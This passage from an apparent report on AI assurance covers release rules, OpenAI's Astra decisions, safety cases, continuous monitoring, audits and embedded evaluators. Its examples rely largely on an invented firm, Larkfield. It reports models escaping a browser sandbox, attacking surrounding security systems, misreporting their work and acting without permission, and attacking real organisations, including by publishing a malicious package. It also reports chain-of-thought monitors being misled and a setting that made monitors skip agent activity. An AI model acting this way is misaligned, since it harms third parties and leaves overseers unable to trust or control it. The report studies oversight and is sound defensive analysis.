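Srivastava proposes a more general set of rules with five possible decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate and retest, or stop. The rules forbid full deployment while a claim tied to a high-consequence harm is unresolved. They allow restricted deployment only with a safeguard outside the model that prevents the harm from reaching people, and evidence that the safeguard works. Offering the agents to only a tenth of customers would reduce the number of people who could be harmed, but it would not qualify because the agents could read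 those customers' records as easily as before.

When managers want an exception, Srivastava allows one if the record includes the reason, the person who approved it and an expiry date. The exception doesn't change the status of the evidence, so an unresolved claim stays unresolved even if the chief executive approves the release. For a high-consequence harm, the person who authorises deployment must also be someone other than the business owner or whoever ran the evaluation.

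A record can satisfy every rule of this kind and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Larkfield's 69% threshold, for example, is no protection if every planted case was obvious.

### "Cannot rule out": the Astra decision

OpenAI already had a rule of this sort when it tested Astra in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a high-level goal.

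On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not shown that Astra met either condition, but it treated its uncertainty as enough reason to act. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to carry on as before.

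The restrictions began at once. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported. It required isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first.

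On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In one assessment the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before restricting Astra, the model would have spent most of August under weaker controls.

The statement about Astra wasn't the only cause of the slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face happened less than a month earlier, and OpenAI cites both events as reasons for its changes that summer, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It is unclear how strictly OpenAI would have acted on the Astra results alone. The episode also concerned uncertainty about a model's abilities, and OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for uncertainty about its monitors, such as a miss rate above which a model must stop using tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*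 also focuses narrowly on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A monitoring gap that could cost a customer $30 million would fall far below that threshold.

### Stating a limit and proceeding

OpenAI released Astra in September even though it was the first model at the Critical level and its safeguards were imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring could not replace good alignment as models became more capable.

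OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. Astra's refusal rate was much better than the 59% of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refusals were backed by classifiers and later detection of abuse. OpenAI had also used the Hugging Face incident to build a test in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But by the rule of three, 30 tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 10%.

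OpenAI kept the most dangerous capabilities, the advanced cybersecurity features, out of the general release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would receive them at first, and that wider access for defenders would follow. OpenAI argued that defenders needed such models to find flaws before attackers did. It also warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

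On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gives its reasons, which most disclosures don't, but it doesn't say whether a refusal rate of, for example, 85% would have delayed the release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 91.5% met a threshold set in advance or was judged good enough once the result was known.

Four weeks later OpenAI made the opposite choice and scrapped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the interview. The evidence was easier to act on this time because the new model did worse than its predecessor on the same measures. OpenAI probably also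 had less to lose by holding back, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train future models from the same base.

### Safety cases before training continues

The Astra rule applied once OpenAI had evidence of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would instead have developers argue that a training run is safe before they continue it. It proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for finished systems, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's proposal extends the idea to models that are still learning.

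Several of OpenAI's guidelines would attach a specific consequence to a stated limitation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist would each review the argument, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. A company that adopted this rule would have to stop when its own tests became unreliable, even if the model had not misbehaved.

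The proposal is weaker than "required" suggests. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a limitation discovered during internal use or after release would need some other rule. All three people with a veto work for the developer. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The second change seems important because, if only successful attempts count, a model could probe its restrictions for weeks without triggering the escalation rules.

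By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so neither check appears to be compulsory.

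Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule that ties the limits of monitoring directly to a consequence. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that developers would commit to not building models beyond a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would set the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki left both the first limit and the milestone to a future industry standard, so the proposal has the right form for a binding rule but does not yet require developers to do anything.

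### Whether such rules punish candour

A rule that penalizes every admitted weakness gives people a reason not to look for weaknesses. Suppose a Larkfield engineer tests the monitor, finds that it misses 44% of problems, and delays a $1 million release. A colleague on another product runs no tests and releases on time. Other staff will notice that the colleague got the bonus and the engineer did not.

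*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that American companies were more likely to change auditor after receiving a qualified opinion. An auditor who knows this has a reason to soften the next opinion. OpenAI has raised a similar concern about competitors. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause in training as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to rivals. That disadvantage is real, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in its rivals slowing down too.

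The most direct remedy is to treat missing evidence at least as strictly as a bad result. If Larkfield has no evidence about its monitoring, it should assume that detection is zero when it applies the release rule. The chance of a problem then stays at 10% after a quiet month, and the product cannot ship. Under this rule, nobody loses a release by testing. The engineer who measures 56% must wait, but so must the colleague who measured nothing, and a measurement of 95% would have allowed the engineer to release. Srivastava's principle that an unresolved claim is not a safe one has the same effect.

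Staff will report a gap more readily if the consequence is proportionate and there is a clear way to lift it. That usually means an added check until the retest, with refusal kept for cases where nothing else would work. Rewards also affect reporting. OpenAI's guidelines would make research managers answerable in their performance reviews for safety cases and for the response to incidents. If the company judges them by how few incidents they report, it will get fewer reports. It would do better to judge them by whether they found problems before someone else did and how quickly they fixed them.

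Stated limitations can't reliably guide decisions if a company can discard an unwelcome result and report that it never ran the test, so someone outside the team must be able to see which tests took place. OpenAI has accepted one such constraint in its agreement with Apollo Research. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

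## What continuous monitoring establishes and what it costs

Larkfield's November tests describe its monitoring as it was in November. An agent can misuse a password on any day of the year, so the company also needs checks that run between tests. Suppose it adds a simple rule about passwords alongside its AI monitor. Its staff and software then go through the same seven steps over and over:

1. Choose a signal. The head of security engineering picks something a program can count, such as each use of a password or access key that the agent's task did not include.
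2. Set a threshold. A single use of an administrator's password raises a flag. For ordinary keys the program waits for the third use in a session, because engineers often forget to list one.
3. Collect the data. Every server sends its command logs to a central store every five minutes.
4. Flag. The program compares each log with the list of keys for that task.
5. Investigate. A reviewer reads the session and asks the engineer whether she gave permission.
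6. Respond. If she did not, whoever runs the server changes the password and repairs the damage.
7. Revise. Each month the team looks at the flags it closed, and at problems other people noticed first, and adjusts the signals and thresholds.

After a month without flags, Larkfield can state that, in sessions with complete logs, no agent used an administrator's password outside its task up to about five minutes ago. A yearly audit can't give such current results. But the lack of flags doesn't show that passwords were the right thing to watch. Running the program more often, even every five seconds, would not catch an agent that creates a new administrator account for itself, because doing so never triggers the rule.

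Some signals need checking less often. The IIA advises auditors to set the frequency based on the level of risk, the cycle of the business process, the effort of setting up the tools and how closely management already monitors. Its examples include daily tests for duplicate payments and monthly scans for missing software updates.

Continuous monitoring can also track settings. The IIA recommends recording the correct configuration of each important control and checking for later changes, because controls often deteriorate before errors appear in the data. Larkfield could count the sessions its monitor reads from each server every night. A similar count at Anthropic would have shown zero for the contractor platforms during the eleven-month gap, provided that someone had included those platforms in the count.

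### Managers' monitoring and auditors' monitoring

Larkfield's internal auditors could run the same password program, but it would then be continuous auditing instead of continuous monitoring. The two differ only in who owns them. In the IIA's Three Lines Model, operational managers are the first line and own the risks, departments such as compliance are the second and challenge the managers' work, and internal audit is the third. Continuous monitoring belongs to the first two lines and continuous auditing to the third.

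The IIA tells auditors to do more of their own checking where management monitors little, and less where management monitors thoroughly. Where monitoring is thorough, they should examine how management responded to past anomalies and who can change the monitoring software. Checking less avoids duplicate work but leaves the auditors more dependent on management's choice of signals. The IIA's list of procedures for this case doesn't include seeded tests, which would show what the monitoring failed to detect.

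Auditors can also lose their independence by maintaining tools for the teams they audit. Suppose an auditor writes a script that compares Larkfield's bill from the model developer with the number of sessions the monitor read, and the engineers adopt it. If she keeps maintaining it, she will be auditing her own work next year. The IIA allows auditors to hand over such tools as long as management takes ownership of them.

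### Fraunhofer's method

Some researchers want to use continuous checks to certify AI systems. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* describes the German research institute's method for continuously assessing whether an AI system meets stated requirements. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification for the method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*.

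The inputs are requirements from laws, standards, customers or the company's own policies. Staff translate each one into a risk, a metric and a threshold. Software then takes measurements from logs, datasets and test results, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status. ETSI illustrates the process with two invented systems, one that drafts replies to customers and one that predicts a shop's sales:

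| | Support assistant | Sales forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No readable personal data in replies or logs | Staff detect and address major changes in the sales data |
| Measurement | Share of replies and log entries in which a scanner finds personal data | An index of how far current data differ from the training data |
| Frequency | Weekly, and at each new release | Daily, and at each new release |
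| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Temporarily non-conformant, with a correction due in eight days |

The method works best for the forecaster, because the firm learns within days that its model needs retraining. The support assistant's pass is less convincing, because the 0.3% includes only the personal data leaks that the scanner found, and the example gives no detection rate for the scanner. If the scanner finds half of all leaks, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant should have failed.

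An outside body can do the assessment. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) proposes that an auditor retrieve data through a standard interface and evaluate it away from the company's premises. A certifying authority would then issue or withdraw the certificate. ETSI also allows a company to assess itself.

The method has had only small trials. An earlier version for cloud security led to a certificate in a pilot with banking industry partners, and Knoblauch and Großmann take this to confirm that it is technically workable. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the newer version on a system that answers questions about medical images, but applied only part of the relevant guidelines. A working pilot doesn't show that certified systems fail less often. Knoblauch also notes in a conference presentation, *Continuous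 Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, that some of the assessment remains manual, translating requirements into metrics can be subjective, and some aspects of quality can't be measured.

Certifiers would also have to decide which changes to a system put its certificate in doubt. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a similar "live certification" for AI developers, find no consensus on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new review.

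### What the EU AI Act will require

ETSI wrote its specification with the EU AI Act in mind. Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written post-market monitoring plan. Under the plan, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the system still complies. According to ETSI, the plan and its results belong in the system's technical documentation, and the procedures in the provider's quality management system. Assessors can then use both as evidence.

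The Act does not require automated or continuous measurement. ETSI presents its method as one way to meet the Act's intent, and expects future European standards to call for something similar.

Amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed providers' duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

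### What it costs

For Larkfield, the largest cost of monitoring is probably reviewers' time. If its monitor wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 monthly sessions, reviewers would have about 1,000 false flags to check each month. At 20 minutes each, these would take 333 hours, the full working time of two of the four reviewers, and cost $20,000 at $60 an hour. The monitor would also flag about 16 real problems, so only about one flag in 64 would identify a real problem.

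Computation used to look like the main obstacle to continuous monitoring. Anthropic found that its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for forbidden content in real time, could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. People still quote that figure, but Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has since cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looks risky.

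In an invented example, the light check adds 0.5% to running costs and sends 2% of traffic to an analysis that would add 23% if it ran on everything. The total overhead is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%. If Larkfield spends $100,000 a month on running its agents, the overhead would be about $1,000 instead of $23,000. These classifiers detect forbidden content, though, while Larkfield's monitor has to follow whole working sessions, so its own overhead could be well above 1%. The light check may also miss problems, which would then never reach the fuller analysis.

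Srikumar and Nguyen expect storage and processing to become impractical for a bank that logs every reasoning step and action of its agents, but they don't give a price. For a company of Larkfield's size, storage alone is cheap. If an average session log takes up two megabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year of logs costs about $48 a month, far less than having an AI model read them.

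Engineering costs are harder to estimate. The IIA suggests introducing continuous auditing in phases over two or more years, and warns that early versions may flag many transactions until staff refine the system. Even a well-funded developer can fall behind on vetting. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring the company was creating training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults.

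Monitoring also reduces people's privacy. Larkfield's logs contain whatever customer records and passwords its agents opened, so the logs are worth stealing. Each false alarm adds to the exposure, because a reviewer reads a session that did not need review. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide, before they build the system, what they will log, who may see it and how long they will keep it.

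They also recommend that companies concentrate monitoring on the agents that could do the most harm. In their view, companies currently choose what to watch based on their engineering budgets. Larkfield could follow this advice by reading every session in which an agent can change a shared server and sampling sessions in which agents only summarise documents.

### How monitoring decays

A monitor can become less useful while it keeps running, for example if staff delete rules that have never flagged anything. The evidence for this comes from analysis, not from counting cases, but the temptation is easy to understand. If an agent at Larkfield creates a secret administrator account about once in three years, even a perfect rule against this has about a 72% chance of flagging nothing in a given year. Before deleting the rule, an engineer should plant a secret account and check whether the rule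 flags it.

Reviewers' judgement can drift as well. The usual worry is that they come to trust the tool and stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged, but they may also wrongly dismiss what it does flag. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not explain why, but a reviewer who has closed 63 false alarms for each real problem may well expect the next flag to be false too. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It also admits that it trusted a safeguard too much, relying largely on the configuration of its test environments to keep models off the internet.

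Staff may also raise thresholds to get fewer alerts. The IIA regards relaxing a threshold as a normal part of maintenance, and often it is, but the monthly figures don't show the real problems that the monitor then misses. Suppose Larkfield raises its threshold, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 400, and the monitor catches 12 real problems instead of 16. Managers see fewer false alarms and fewer incidents, and both look like progress. There is little direct evidence that this happens at AI companies. The closest is that Anthropic acknowledges sometimes changing the filters in front of its reviewers without measuring what they discard. Larkfield can guard against this by running the same seeded tests before and after every change.

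### Searching old logs for a new kind of failure

Stored logs let a company search for a problem that nobody had thought of when it happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began searching its own records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within a day, Anthropic had identified the three break-ins at real organisations among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

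The break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. In one case the model had published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Until then it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

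The first count was too low because the AI agent Anthropic used to speed up the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, its own model, for review. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search, although the scan and Claude's review could each still miss a break-in, and Claude may share some weaknesses with the models it was checking.

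Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models had attacked real systems. In July it wrote that they had believed the systems were part of a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

Old incidents make good test cases for new monitors. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but its new after-the-fact monitors, which read the chain of thought, missed the booby-trapped package. Because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitors treated them as simulated. Anthropic would not have learned this from a planted case in which the agent openly admits the offence in its reasoning.

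A search like this depends on how long the company keeps its records. In ETSI's example of the support assistant, the firm keeps evidence for 180 days. At least 182 days passed between Anthropic's January break-in and its discovery, so under that rule the transcript would already have been deleted. Larkfield has to weigh longer retention against the privacy of the people in its logs. For example, it could keep the commands for two years and delete the customer records after three months.

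### Could a company rely mainly on monitoring?

The best argument for continuous monitoring is that AI systems change too fast for periodic audits. Audits typically happen every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS, and Knoblauch and Großmann point out that any changes between them go unaudited. If Larkfield updates its agents monthly, a yearly audit examines one version in twelve. Even if the auditor never misses anything, a problem that starts on a random day will have existed for six months on average by the next audit. The monitor reads nearly every session and has a chance to catch the problem the same day.

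Companies can also prepare for a test they know is coming. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. It argues for auditing AI systems for as long as they are in use, since much of the behaviour that matters appears only after release. Good behaviour is harder to stage in 100,000 ordinary sessions a month than during one auditor's visit.

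All of this assumes that someone has chosen the right signals, and usually the monitored company chooses them. That choice can determine whether a system passes. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the program was fair by another standard, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. Either side could have monitored its own measure for years without learning that the other side's claim was also correct. Vadlamani and colleagues add that the field lacks even an agreed specification of safety to monitor against.

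Technical protections only partly answer the objection. Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that a company could alter data gathered on its own premises, and propose collecting the data in a part of the computer that the company cannot tamper with. That would stop Larkfield from falsifying its password figures, but it would not make Larkfield count new administrator accounts. ETSI's specification allows an outside body to evaluate the measurements, but the organisation itself still chooses the requirements.

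A company can choose the wrong things to monitor without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic had expanded the monitoring of its internal coding agents before the summer of 2026, and later wrote that this expansion had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. A test range full of fictional targets had seemed to pose little risk. An outsider who received only the figures from the coding agents would have had no reason to ask about the test range.

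## What independent audits and embedded evaluators establish

An outside auditor who had to vouch for all of Anthropic's monitoring might well have asked about that test range, because auditors start from a claim that someone wants to rely on and look for anything that could make it false.

### From claim to report

Suppose a bank is considering Larkfield's coding agents and wants assurance about the monitoring, so Larkfield hires an audit firm. Larkfield first proposes to claim that its monitoring is "effective". No test could disprove that, so the auditor asks for something more precise. They agree on the claim that if an agent uses a password nobody gave it, an engineer who can act will learn of it within two days at least nine times in ten.

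Next the auditor decides how much evidence is enough. She will run 60 seeded tests and accept the claim only if at most one fails. With one failure, she could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, but two failures would leave her just short of that confidence. She writes these criteria down before the tests begin, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, because measures chosen by the company may not cover its weak points. But there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI developers, so two competent auditors could set different thresholds.

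Larkfield and its auditor then agree on the scope. An audit's findings can all be correct and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine a well-behaved public product while an internal version has much broader permissions. The company may change its settings after the visit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a harmless agent gains access to a new tool. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed. Larkfield's auditor therefore insists on including the old server, although Larkfield offered only the main ones. She leaves out employees' personal AI accounts, which Larkfield has no right to inspect.

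She asks for access to the logs, the monitor's instructions, the flags reviewers closed and the limitations register, and for interviews with the reviewers. She keeps the planted sessions secret because staff who had seen them could adjust the monitor to catch exactly those.

During the tests she plants the 60 sessions across all the servers and repeats some of Larkfield's own tests to see whether she gets the same results. She also draws 300 ordinary sessions at random. Only about 20 of Larkfield's 100,000 monthly sessions contain a real problem, so her sample has a 6% chance of including even one. She can use the sample to check whether the logs are complete, but she can learn almost nothing from it about how often agents misbehave.

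An engineer learns of the problem in time in 58 of the 60 tests. That is 97%, well above nine in ten, but two failures are one more than she can accept, so she concludes that the evidence does not establish the claim. Larkfield can correct factual errors in her draft and have its objections recorded. It can also ask for more tests, but she should fix the new number in advance, because a company that keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough will sometimes pass by luck.

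The auditor's report states the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, the recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusion is valid. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor states that, in her opinion, the claim is correct. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor states only that nothing she saw suggests the claim is wrong.

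When an auditor giving limited assurance finds nothing, that result is only as informative as the search was thorough, and the same is true of a month without monitoring alerts. A hurried reader may still take either for a pass. The bank should ask how likely the auditor was to find a problem if there was one.

If Larkfield refused to hand over the old server's logs, the auditor could not leave the server out and issue a clean report. Under the international standard ISA 705, a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence about something significant must issue a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the part in doubt. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must issue a disclaimer, which states that she cannot form an opinion. She must also explain why the evidence is missing, since readers should respond differently to a shortage of time than to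 a company's refusal to cooperate.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal as evidence against the claim. That seems sensible, because a company with something to hide would otherwise prefer a disclaimer to a bad result.

AI evaluators sometimes decline to give a view. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organisation's assessments, records that Apollo declined in February 2026 to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo did report detailed findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6.

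### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

"Limited" and "reasonable" don't tell a reader what an auditor of an AI company had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that do:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | The company's own statements, largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 |
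| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; favourable results that the company picked out | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring infrastructure works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
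| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented an unknown way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They call the levels preliminary sketches. Nobody has yet compared how many problems audits at different levels find.

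Larkfield's audit falls between the first two levels. The auditor repeated some of the company's tests but relied on Larkfield for the list of servers. If the engineers ran agents on a server they forgot to mention, she would miss those agents. She could reduce that dependence by asking the model developer directly how many sessions it had billed.

### The case for periodic audits, and against

An audit gives a skilled person time to investigate things that no automated check was set up to cover, such as whether Larkfield's agents can create administrator accounts. The auditor also doesn't answer to the people who built the monitoring, so she has less reason to avoid awkward questions.

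An auditor judges a specific claim about a fixed configuration over a fixed period. If the number of flags at Larkfield falls in June, the managers can argue about whether the agents, the monitor or the threshold changed. Someone else can re-examine the configuration behind an audit conclusion, which makes the conclusion easier to dispute and correct.

That is also its main drawback, since Larkfield may replace the agents' model a week after the auditor leaves. Her samples are also small. Sixty tests for password misuse provide no evidence about whether agents copy source code, and testing for ten kinds of problem as thoroughly would take 600.

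Larkfield also has time to prepare for the audit. Suppose its reviewers normally escalate 70% of the flagged problems that are real, but 90% during the audit because they read more carefully. The auditor would measure an overall detection rate of 72%, although the rate for the rest of the year is 56%. She can reduce this effect by planting tests over several months without announcing when. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among the options for AI developers.

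Larkfield chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again. Even if her fee doesn't depend on the result, her next contract might. In other fields, auditors often regard a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because a firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

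Working without pay makes an evaluator only partly independent of the company it investigates. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But METR still needs OpenAI's permission to return.

Companies can't easily find other assessors, either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, noted that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that without technical standards their methods varied.

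### A regulator's criticism and an auditor's reply

In 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, criticised this kind of assurance after examining how a group of large firms used AI. Many of the firms relied on samples and on checks at a single point in time, methods APRA called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous checks for drift, bias or failing controls.

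Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, accepts the criticism in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026), but rejects a conclusion he often hears drawn from it, that continuous checks can replace audits. He points out that a continuous check is itself software, with metrics and thresholds that somebody chose. If an AI model judges whether agents behave well, someone has to establish that the judge is reliable, and using a second AI model to do so raises the same question about the second model. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem. He thinks the chain of checks has to end with a qualified, independent person who examines the checking system on a particular day.

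ETSI's specification for continuous assessment supports his view, even though it criticises traditional audits as snapshots. Before the automated cycle can start, the people who rely on it must review and approve the document that turns requirements into metrics and thresholds. They repeat the review only after significant changes. If an outside body does the assessment, it must verify or formally accept that document. For ETSI's invented support assistant, a reviewer should ask at this point what share of personal data leaks the scanner finds.

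Brown's business benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning holds for Larkfield, whose password program cannot show that passwords were the right thing to watch. He is less convincing about who has to do the review. ETSI also allows companies to assess themselves, and an outside professional can misjudge a monitor too, so adding another reviewer never produces certainty. Seeded tests would give the bank better grounds for trust than a professional's signature.

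APRA and Brown disagree less than they seem to. APRA criticises audits of an AI system's behaviour, which may change from week to week, while Brown mainly defends audits of the monitoring, which usually changes more slowly. APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Brown responds that a company unable to audit an AI system will not be able to build a trustworthy continuous check on it either.

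### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, and many still do. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. OpenAI provided the model's raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

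Remote tests can reveal a model's capabilities, but not whether anyone at the developer would notice if it misbehaved. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. These evaluators can use internal systems, read documents and question staff, usually in the developer's offices.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrate the advantage. Its evaluator found that changing a single setting could cause the company to mislabel its agents' activity, making its monitors much less likely to examine that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. At Larkfield, an embedded evaluator might hear over lunch that the reviewers always close flags from the nightly update agent without opening them, which she would not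 find in the logs.

Working on site can also protect secrets better than remote access. The developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what leaves the building, so it can show evaluators material it would never send over the internet.

Evaluators who work on site can still lack access to evidence. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's premises, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

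Companies have reasons to hesitate before hosting embedded evaluators. The evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and their notes may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, companies that host them take on legal risks that other companies avoid.

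Other industries have long accepted inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office in the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. These arrangements suggest that a company can host outsiders for long periods without losing control of its secrets. They are weaker evidence that embedded AI evaluators will be effective, because nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have legal authority, while an embedded evaluator at an AI company has only a contract whose terms the company negotiates.

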